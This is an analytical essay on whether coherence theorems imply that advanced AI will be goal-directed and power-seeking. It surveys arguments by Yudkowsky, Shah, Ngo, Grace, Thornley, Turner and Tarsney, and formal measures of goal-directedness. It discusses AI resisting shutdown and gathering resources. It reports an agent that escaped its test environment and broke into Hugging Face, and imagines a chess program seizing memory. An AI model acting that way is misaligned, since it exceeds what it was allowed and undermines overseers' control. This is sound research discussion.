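Whether a goal concerns states of the world or whole histories also matters in a dispute about the dangers of advanced AI. According to one well-known argument, a highly capable AI system won't keep making choices that leave it worse off for nothing, as the victim of a money pump does, and an agent that avoids all such choices maximises expected utility. On this argument, an expected utility maximiser whose goals differ even slightly from ours is dangerous, because it will gather resources and resist being switched off.

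Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, set out the first part of this argument in 2015. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) quotes its core. Yudkowsky holds that violations of the axioms "correspond to qualitatively destructive or dominated behaviors". A behaviour is dominated if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He argues that strong and general enough optimisation should remove any violation "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable", so people could not predict any particular violation in advance.

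Yudkowsky's conclusion allows the agent to make mistakes, as long as we can't foresee them. If we could spot a mistake that left the agent worse off, an agent much cleverer than us could spot it too, and would presumably stop making it.

### Three agents without goals

Rohin Shah used the step-by-step version of the indicator utility in a reply to this argument, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah describes a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows an enormous table of actions filled in at random. All three maximise some utility function over histories, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them, but none seems to be pursuing a goal.

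If every behaviour maximises some utility function, an argument that all utility maximisers are dangerous implies that every behaviour is dangerous, including a robot's twitching. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the agent's utility depends on.

A small example shows how much an argument can depend on such a premise. Suppose a robot can either twitch or keep still. In one room, twitching turns a lamp on and keeping still turns it off. In another room, the wiring is reversed. The robot can see which room it is in, so it has four possible policies.

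| What utility may depend on | Policies with a strict representation (of 4) | Is "always twitch" one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lamp is on | 2 | No |
| How the robot moves | 2 | Yes |
| The whole history | 4 | Yes |

If the robot cares only about the lamp, it must twitch in one room and keep still in the other. A robot that twitches in both either doesn't care about the lamp or also cares about something else. We can rule out the twitching robot only by assuming that its utility depends on the results of its movements.

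Shah finds the same gap in the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a designer means to assign 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but accidentally assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. The utility function is slightly wrong, but the mistake is not catastrophic. The fear makes more sense if the designer gets a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

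Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, since it might have an excellent model of the world and know how to change it without using that knowledge to choose its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a machine, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any theorem about utility. Shah also expects that an agent which explicitly stores a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function must be fairly simple to fit inside a machine.

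In a later comment, Shah asks us to imagine a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. The argument for AI risk should work just as well there. But most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern probabilities, so in that world they require little more than transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It would be strange if we could infer from this that an AI will kill everyone.

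Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. A ranking of ten outcomes replaces a list of 45 pairwise choices, and ten utilities replace an infinite list of choices between lotteries. But whether an AI is dangerous depends mostly on which outcomes it ranks highest, and the axioms don't specify that.

### Coherence over time

Ngo, who largely agrees with Shah, asks what it would mean for real behaviour to be coherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to an agent's preferences among mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. Yudkowsky's argument is about an agent's observable behaviour over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence.

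We can treat outcomes as snapshots of the world at an instant. An agent is then coherent if we can assign a fixed value to each snapshot so that the agent always chooses the action with the best expected future. We can also treat an outcome as the entire course of the universe. Any series of choices is then coherent, because some utility function ranks the universes containing those choices highest.

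Ngo describes an agent that pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go from there to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. The agent may like travelling in a circle, if outcomes are whole sequences of events. But if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, and the agent could have stayed where it was, the trip is a mistake. Whatever fixed values it places on being in each city, staying in its favourite would be at least as good as touring all three, and would save \$150 per circuit.

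Yudkowsky uses a trip like this to illustrate incoherence, so he must have something like snapshots in mind. But no coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about snapshots, and people often care about more than that. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single moment when the state of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, just as the commuter's morning journey may leave no trace in the evening. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

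The definition based on snapshots also excludes less than it seems. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, so strictly speaking the trip ends in a different state from the one it began in. If such differences count, no agent ever faces the same choice twice, so its choices can't contradict each other. Otherwise, someone has to decide which differences matter, as Broome did for Maurice and Herb.

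Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and should instead talk about goal-directedness, a term that is openly subjective and doesn't exclude the goals people actually have. In a later note, Ngo lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument. Ngo's conclusion seems too pessimistic about prediction. An engineer could predict that an AI system won't pay to travel in circles, on the assumption that it doesn't care about sunburn or memories of the trip. This prediction has content because it could turn out to be wrong, but that content comes from the assumption about what the system cares about.

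### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, whose instrumental reward functions appeared in the previous section, reviewed Shah's article about a year after it came out. Kosoy agreed that the theorems don't show that an agent has goals, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said they did. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, and that expected utility is therefore the right mathematical model for it.

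Steve Omohundro's influential paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) fits this reading. Omohundro argues that very different AI systems would all try to protect themselves and acquire resources, but he begins by defining an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them. Shah replied to Kosoy that it hardly matters what Yudkowsky meant, because many readers had come away believing that the theorems alone imply goals.

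Kosoy accepted that calling a goal-directed agent an expected utility maximiser is still vacuous without further constraints, though restricting its utility to instrumental reward functions would help. The remaining disagreement was about engineering. Shah offered Google Maps as a system that plans well without seeking power. Kosoy answered that Google Maps plans only within a model that people have given it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and any good model would include the fact that resources are useful. Leaving people to carry out the plans might not help either, because someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is effectively an extension of the machine.

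Another critic found Shah's claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function wildly misleading. The critic argued that in practice we usually know what counts as a resource, so we can use the theorems to make predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food, and that we can often find out what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen. Shah conceded that expected utility maximisation isn't vacuous if we know what the system would do in those situations, but pointed out that the argument for AI risk was supposed to work for any intelligent system, before we know anything else about it.

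Shah may have conceded too much. The indicator utility covers every possible history, including the ones that never occur, so a complete list of what the robot would do doesn't refute the hypothesis that it maximises some utility function over histories. Counterfactual behaviour can refute it only if the same outcome is an option in several choices, as when we offered the sandwich eater's two-day lunch plans in different pairs.

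### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two objections to Shah. The first is that coherence could matter without excluding any behaviour, if it makes some behaviours more likely than others. The second is that finding a utility function that explains an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has.

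Grace calls the twitching creature Alex. The indicator utility makes Alex's twitches optimal, but suppose they come from conflicting urges. If Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it probably will, and it will then behave differently. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple is more likely to drive off.

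A more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for \$7, and then takes a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 a week for a worse membership than the original \$5 one. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs one against the other.

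Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes coherent, it is much more likely to settle on trading about twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, as a company does if it doesn't keep replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

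This argument still depends on how the agent distinguishes between outcomes. Grace grants that an agent which values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays, and at ten on other days, isn't incoherent and so has no internal pressure to change. Any pressure would have to come from outside. For example, if the agent's owner refuses to buy a red ball for \$13, and the agent then buys one for \$15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. The owner may want to alter the agent, but mainly to make its preferences match the owner's.

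AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary also written by Grace, lists the conditions for an agent to make its preferences coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for the problem to be worth its attention, see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its preferences. The pressure to do so could be so weak that it often makes no difference. Humans are some evidence for this, since many people still violate the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years, as Grace notes.

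In the discussion under Grace's article, Shah and Grace found they mostly agreed. They distinguished between weakly having goals, such as having some drive towards something at least some of the time, and strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure Grace described could turn the first kind of agent into the second. Shah had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Shah's title originally said "imply" instead of "entail". Rob Bensinger suggested the change in the same discussion because people often use "imply" to mean "make more likely".

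Ngo's more basic objection was that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility functions to the "health points" of computer game characters, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but trying to maximise them wouldn't help a doctor design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing that doctors should rank patients by something like health points would be a great advance, even if it left terms like "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such numbers might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said they wouldn't help them understand how a liver works.

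The analogy weakens Grace's argument without refuting it. We don't need a complete theory of preferences to recognise that the couple in the second car disagree. But we can't predict how an AI system will resolve its conflicts without knowing what is in conflict, and we can't learn that from the axioms.

### Preferences with gaps

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley found that none of the theorems people usually cite for this claim establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete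 and transitive.

Completeness is the weak point. Suppose an agent has no preference between a boat and a piano, and still has none if we add £1 to either. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever came with the extra £1.

If the agent holds the piano, it may decline to swap it for the boat plus £1. On another occasion, when it holds the boat, it may decline to swap it for the piano plus £1. If utility depends only on what the agent ends up with, and more money is better, these choices require

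$$U(\text{piano})\ge U(\text{boat}+£1)>U(\text{boat})\ge U(\text{piano}+£1)>U(\text{piano}),$$

which is impossible. But neither refusal leaves the agent with something it likes less than what it turned down. (If it knew that both offers would come one after the other, it could accept both and gain £2, and its preferences allow that too.)

A trader might still exploit the gap. The agent trades the boat and £1 for the piano, then trades the piano for the boat alone, and has lost £1. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than something it has already turned down. Having given up the boat and £1, it would then keep the piano rather than accept the boat alone, and its preferences would remain incomplete.

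Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book uses money pumps to defend all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, objected that this policy is unreasonable. When the trader offers the boat alone, the boat with £1 is no longer available. The agent doesn't prefer the piano to the boat, so at that point it has no reason to refuse. Gustafsson added that completing its preferences would protect the agent just as well.

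Thornley was willing to grant that the agent has no such reason. But the argument about AI is a prediction of what advanced systems will do, and an AI with a good memory might follow the policy whether or not doing so is rationally permissible. If two policies both prevent the loss, we can't infer that an agent has complete preferences from the fact that it avoids losses. This reply seems right. Gustafsson's view would matter more to the prediction if we had reason to think that very capable systems ignore their past choices.

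Others in the discussion asked whether the policy makes preferences complete in practice, since each refusal rules out some later choices. Thornley answered that it does so only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. Another critic thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system without it. Someone suggested markets. If a trade needs everyone's consent, a group may reject both a swap and its reverse, because somebody would lose each time.

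An agent with many gaps in its preferences may also have to think for a long time to close them consistently, and if it closes them carelessly it may end up with circular preferences, which are easier to exploit than gaps. It's also unclear who would run money pumps against a superintelligent AI. The usual reply is that nobody expects perfect coherence, and the fear is only that people won't be able to rely on an AI's mistakes when they need to shut it down.

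Thornley and Shah object to the argument for different reasons. Thornley treats outcomes as a short list of items, such as boats and pianos, and an agent choosing among these can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. Shah treats outcomes as whole histories, which means that any agent, including Thornley's, maximises some utility function whatever it does.

### What most goals have in common

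Another way to supply the missing premise is to ask what most utility functions would lead an agent to do. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about Markov decision processes with randomly chosen rewards. They showed that, for most reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the distant future tends to go where it can reach more final states. Turner accepts that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, but these are unusual.

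Suppose a robot can enter either a cupboard or a control room, and then presses one of three buttons there. The buttons in the control room lead to three different worlds, B, C and D. The buttons in the cupboard do nothing, so the world stays in its current state, A. If we draw a utility for each world independently from the same continuous distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best. The robot should therefore enter the control room for three-quarters of the utility functions drawn this way.

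If we assign the utilities to histories instead, there are six outcomes, because pressing the first button in the cupboard is a different history from pressing the second. Three of the six start with the cupboard and three with the control room, so the tendency disappears. It comes back if entering the cupboard switches the robot off, since the robot then can't press any buttons and only one history starts there.

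| What gets a random utility | Outcomes via cupboard | Outcomes via control room | Chance that the control room is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final world | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The history, with buttons in both rooms | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| The history, if the cupboard switches the robot off | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |

The first two rows describe the same robot in the same building and differ only in whether pressing a useless button creates a new outcome. Random utilities therefore don't remove the need to decide what counts as an outcome, and that decision can change the prediction from a clear tendency to no tendency.

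The tendency also doesn't depend on maximising. A robot that always chose the *worst* world would also enter the control room three-quarters of the time. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved similar results in 2022 for agents that choose noisily, settle for a good enough outcome, or do as badly as possible. The results come from counting the outcomes each action makes available, so they rely little on the coherence theorems.

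Engineers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner acknowledges this but thinks we can still learn a lot from the theorems about the pressures that optimisation creates. An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, doesn't assume that goals are random, but it does assume that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly more. If such an agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, it will use up that region's resources. The twitching robot doesn't meet this assumption, because more resources wouldn't help it twitch as its utility function requires.

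In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a result that assumes less about goals and environments. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and its utility function can assign any numbers to the outcomes. Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing this function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of possible utilities.

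Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals in this sense, but that this may not help us predict much. Without some knowledge of the agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power.

A choice between outcome A for certain and an even chance of B or C shows how this can happen. If agents of some kind usually find one of the three outcomes good and the other two worthless, A is the better choice only a third of the time. If they usually find two good and one worthless, A is the better choice two-thirds of the time. So treating A, B and C exactly alike doesn't tell us which option most agents would take.

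Tarsney finds that predictions are more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If one option lets the agent bring about any outcome it wants, no other option can be better, whatever the agent's utility function. But this too depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, no option gives an agent access to all of them, because an agent that seizes power cannot bring about a history in which it declined to.

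Tarsney also assumes that the agent, unlike Thornley's, maximises expected utility and ignores its own past choices. Tarsney treats this as an account of what it means to pursue goals rationally, and is sceptical of Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation would produce such agents.

### Training on outcomes

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's article. One commenter thought Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. An AI that trades three kinds of fruit in a circle, paying a cent for each swap, could in principle value the swaps themselves. But reinforcement learning usually grades an AI on later outcomes, so a system that kept losing three cents per round would get low grades, and training would remove the habit. The commenter thought evolution had given animals fairly consistent desires for the same reason.

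The commenter also cited a recent incident as evidence that real systems don't end up with odd preferences over histories. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agent powered by OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

In reply, another commenter divided the argument for AI risk into two parts. The first is an explanation of why the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is an argument that a very capable agent that cares about them is dangerous. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough by itself. Training on outcomes is a good explanation for the first part, and developers already train AI systems this way. The commenter strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes,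 but thought the lack of a proof left an opportunity for safety research.

The two commenters disagree less about AI than about what the original argument contained. Shah's robot refutes the argument if it was supposed to follow from coherence alone, but not if it always included the fact that training rewards outcomes. A third participant called Shah's title false and misleading but the article's reasoning sound. The title's defenders replied that an agent that perfectly satisfies its own preferences isn't incoherent just because those preferences don't concern outcomes. Defining "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes" would make goal-directedness follow almost by definition.

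Training excludes some behaviour, but which behaviour depends on the grader. A grader who counts the fruit and money left at the end will penalise the circle of trades, while one who pays two cents for every swap will encourage it. The trivial representation still applies after training, because every deterministic agent maximises its own indicator utility, including one that has learned not to trade in circles. But a simpler utility function, on fruit and money, may now also fit the trained system's behaviour, and that function can help us predict what the system will do next.

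Even a system that cares about outcomes may care about only a narrow range of them. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves. They don't try to take over other computers for more processing power, although this could help them win. One participant in the earlier discussion imagined how a chess program might learn to take resources from other programs. If its search used up all the computer's memory, the operating system might shut down other programs to free some, and the chess program would play better. Training could reinforce this habit without the program ever representing the other programs. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had a much wider choice of actions than a chess program, and could reach systems outside its test.

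## Telling a goal-directed agent from a simple device

We usually predict a chess program's moves by asking what would help it win, and a falling stone's path by applying the laws of motion. Dennett called the first method the intentional stance and the second the physical stance. He held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This suggests that, although a chess program and a twitching robot both maximise some utility function, we can tell them apart by comparing how well, or how briefly, we can predict their behaviour from each stance.

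*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives three examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so the physical stance works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo simply reacts to the board position, but "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

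### Counting bits

Fernandez makes the idea more precise in a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposing that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that just prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour. A program could instead model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement whose consequences match what the robot does, but it would be much longer and predict no better. Fernandez compares using the longer program to explaining an event by saying that a witch did it.

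The three-step agent's policy, for example, consists of seven choices between L and R, so it takes 7 bits to write down. Its indicator utility also takes 7 bits, because there are 128 of these functions, one for each policy. A program that uses the indicator utility also needs instructions for maximising it, so it must be longer than one that just stores the policy.

Suppose a robot on an 8 × 8 grid always goes to one corner by a shortest route, moving vertically first if it has a choice. Naming one target among 64 squares takes 6 bits. If the robot starts once from each of the other 63 squares, it makes 448 moves, all of which can be predicted from the target and instructions for finding routes. A table that lists one of four moves for each of the 63 squares takes 126 bits.

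Suppose the instructions for finding routes take 500 bits. On one grid, the table is shorter, at 126 bits against 506 for the program with a goal. But if we keep the target and add walls in various places, the table needs roughly another 126 bits for each new layout, while the program can take the layout as an input. With five layouts, the table needs about 630 bits and the program still needs 506.

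As with AIXI's prior, these lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in route finder, the 500 bits might shrink to 10, and the goal would give the shorter description on the first grid. Fernandez points out that changing the language can shift the comparison by at most a fixed number of bits. That limit is reassuring if we have watched the robot in a hundred layouts, where the table would need about 12,600 bits, but it doesn't help much if we have seen only a few dozen moves.

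It is also hard to say which programs describe a mechanism. If every program does, then "find the shortest route to this corner" is a mechanical description too. As Orseau and colleagues note, the goal description's advantage can then never exceed the fixed length of the planning instructions, however long we watch. Penalising slow programs would weaken this limit, but it might make everything look like an agent, because their framework doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice. So the observer has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of description, because simplicity alone doesn't settle this, much as it couldn't separate a person's goals from their errors.

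### A Bayesian test

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. A *device* is a rule that gives the probabilities of a system's next output from its past inputs and outputs. An *agent* chooses its outputs to maximise a utility function, but sometimes makes mistakes. Let $x$ be the inputs and $y$ the outputs. Each device $d$ has a prior weight $w_d$, and each utility function $u$ has a prior weight $w_u$. The probabilities of the observed outputs under the two kinds of explanation are

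$$M_d=\sum_d w_d\,P(y\mid x,d),\qquad M_g=\sum_u w_u\,P(y\mid x,u).$$

If agents and devices are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its own last move and to what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes $4\times6=24$ situations with four possible moves in each, and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. Devices can also be random, and the prior treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely. If the triangle makes the same move all $n$ times it meets a situation, the device hypothesis gives those moves a probability of

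$$\frac{6}{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

For ten repetitions this is about 1 in 286, compared with less than one in a million for random guessing.

There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The agent makes a best move for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. The prior on $\varepsilon$ is uniform from 0 to 1. If the triangle makes the best move for one goal $T$ times in a row, and no other move is ever equally good, the probability of its moves given that goal is $1/(T+1)$.

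The table shows $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$ for each path, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
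| Changed targets halfway, if goals can't change | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changed targets halfway, if goals can change | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

(For the wall-follower, the final probability printed in the paper implies a gap of 17.24, not the 25.46 between these scores. Either gap strongly favours the device.)

The direct route to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as likely for an agent as for a simple device. The slow route to the blue balloon is nearly 100,000 times as likely for an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there by accident. An agent can therefore pass this test without being very good at getting what it wants.

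For random movement, the test gives the device hypothesis a probability of 92%. This means only that the device hypothesis fits slightly less badly than the goal-directed agent hypothesis. Guessing every move at random would score 138.6, which is better than either.

The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer allows. When the triangle changed targets, it looked like a device if agents had to keep one goal, and like an agent if they could switch. The test excludes the hypothesis that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, because it only includes balloons as goals. It also gives agents a complete map but lets devices see only one square ahead, which rules out a device that finds the magenta balloon by counting its steps.

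McGregor and colleagues present their "no-go theorem" about deterministic systems as a challenge to this kind of test. The test here still works because it allows only four goals, which can explain very few paths.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a system a score instead of sorting it into one of two categories. They begin with a utility function $U$ and ask what it predicts for agents of every level of skill. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Call the set of these policies $\Pi_U$. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ is how much better the best of them predicts $\pi$'s decisions than random guessing does:

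$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb E_\pi\sum_k\left[\ln\pi'(a_k\mid s_k)-\ln\frac1N\right],$$

where $a_k$ is the $k$th decision, $s_k$ is the information it depends on, and $N$ is the number of options.

Their example is a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and $U$ is 1 for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The best prediction is also 80%, with an average log-probability of $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$. A 50% guess gives $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative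 score instead.

Now apply the same calculation to the robot that twitches in two rooms with opposite wiring, assuming each room is equally likely. A goal about the lamp predicts twitching with some probability $p$ in one room and $1-p$ in the other. Since the robot always twitches, the best prediction sets $p=\frac12$, which is no better than guessing, so the robot's MEG towards the lamp is 0. Its MEG towards its own movements is 0.69, the maximum.

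With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible goal-directedness score towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. They exclude the trivial utility functions by measuring goal-directedness towards other things, such as states of the world, but an agent's score may be misleadingly low if the observer forgets to include something it cares about. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as another option.

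When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of functions for the one with the highest score. On a grid where wind can push the agent towards a cliff, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward with one goal square. The score fell to 16.8 with three goal squares, because more policies do well on an easier task, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When a neural network supplied the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if only those were rewarded. The search can miss the highest score, because the method guarantees only a lower bound. With one goal square it found a score of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward.

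A theorem limits how far ahead the observer has to look. If an agent's actions affect next week only by affecting tomorrow, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. But MEG can be very sensitive to small differences between policies, because two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

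### Laptops, mice and other observers

Shah objected to Fernandez's proposal by pointing out that many people without technical knowledge, including some of Shah's relatives, predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals. Shah asked whether these people should worry that their laptops will take over the world. One reply was that a mouse also has goals, but nobody concludes that mice are dangerous. On this view, the danger grows with the power of the optimiser in our best model of the system.

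The reply explains why laptops aren't dangerous, but whether a laptop counts as an agent or a mechanism still depends on whether its owner or an engineer is describing it. Fernandez accepts that one version of the proposal depends on the observer's abilities. Even someone with a chess program's source code would usually predict its next move faster by looking for a good move than by working through the code by hand. The version based on program length doesn't depend on the observer's skill, but no general method can find the shortest program.

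Another commenter doubted that the definition would help with the most important cases. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best described as a utility maximiser, we would have to work out what it does and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably say directly whether it would deceive us.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all three goals would lead to the same moves. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard would instead observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many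 agents.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it is goal-directed. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since the small networks only sorted points into groups and never had to plan.

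Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system. MEG depends on the choice of utility function, variables and environment, but it isn't subjective, because two observers who agree on those choices will calculate the same MEG, and their predictions can turn out to be wrong.

Some newer work assigns the model a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated its abilities. The score measures how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned task,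 not whether the model has goals of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with an examination of internal representations.

### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know how a machine works inside, and ask whether its internal states could be beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) The observer assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. The interpretation is consistent if changes in the machine's internal state always match Bayes' rule. The machine counts as an agent if its actions are also optimal given those beliefs and some reward.

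A machine with three internal states can follow one of the best plans for collecting 1s in the three-step example. It starts in a state that we interpret as believing that the two environments are equally likely, and it presses L. If it sees a 1, it moves to a state that we interpret as certainty that L works, and it keeps pressing L. If it sees a 0, it moves to a state that we interpret as certainty that R works, and it presses R. This interpretation would fail if the machine switched from "L works" to "R works" after seeing another 1, because evidence for L could not justify that change.

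Unlike Dennett and Orseau and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo don't ask whether the interpretation predicts better than a mechanical description. They also don't require the beliefs to be true, so our machine has the same interpretation even in a world where neither button does anything. If the observer can choose any hidden world and reward, even the twitching robot qualifies, because the observer can choose a world with only one state and a constant reward. The test becomes informative once we specify a particular decision problem, since most machines don't solve that one.

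### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) fixes the goals in advance and requires the agent to achieve them in the real environment. Each goal is an instruction such as "go to this state, press this button, then reach that state". The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The paper proves that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can work out how the environment behaves.

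The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp with probability $p$. We tell the agent that it can either start with L and then turn on the lamp at most $k$ times in 20 presses, or start with R and then turn it on more than $k$ times. Its first move shows which result is more likely. If $p=0.35$, a perfect agent starts with R for every $k$ up to 6 and with L from 7 onwards, so we can estimate $p$ as $7/20$. In general, the error of the estimate $\hat p$ is at most

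$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p=\frac12$, a perfect agent and goals of 101 steps, the error is about 0.07. With goals of 10,001 steps, it falls to 0.01, even if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. Agents that care only about the next step are a true exception, because they can act optimally with policies that contain no information about the environment's probabilities.

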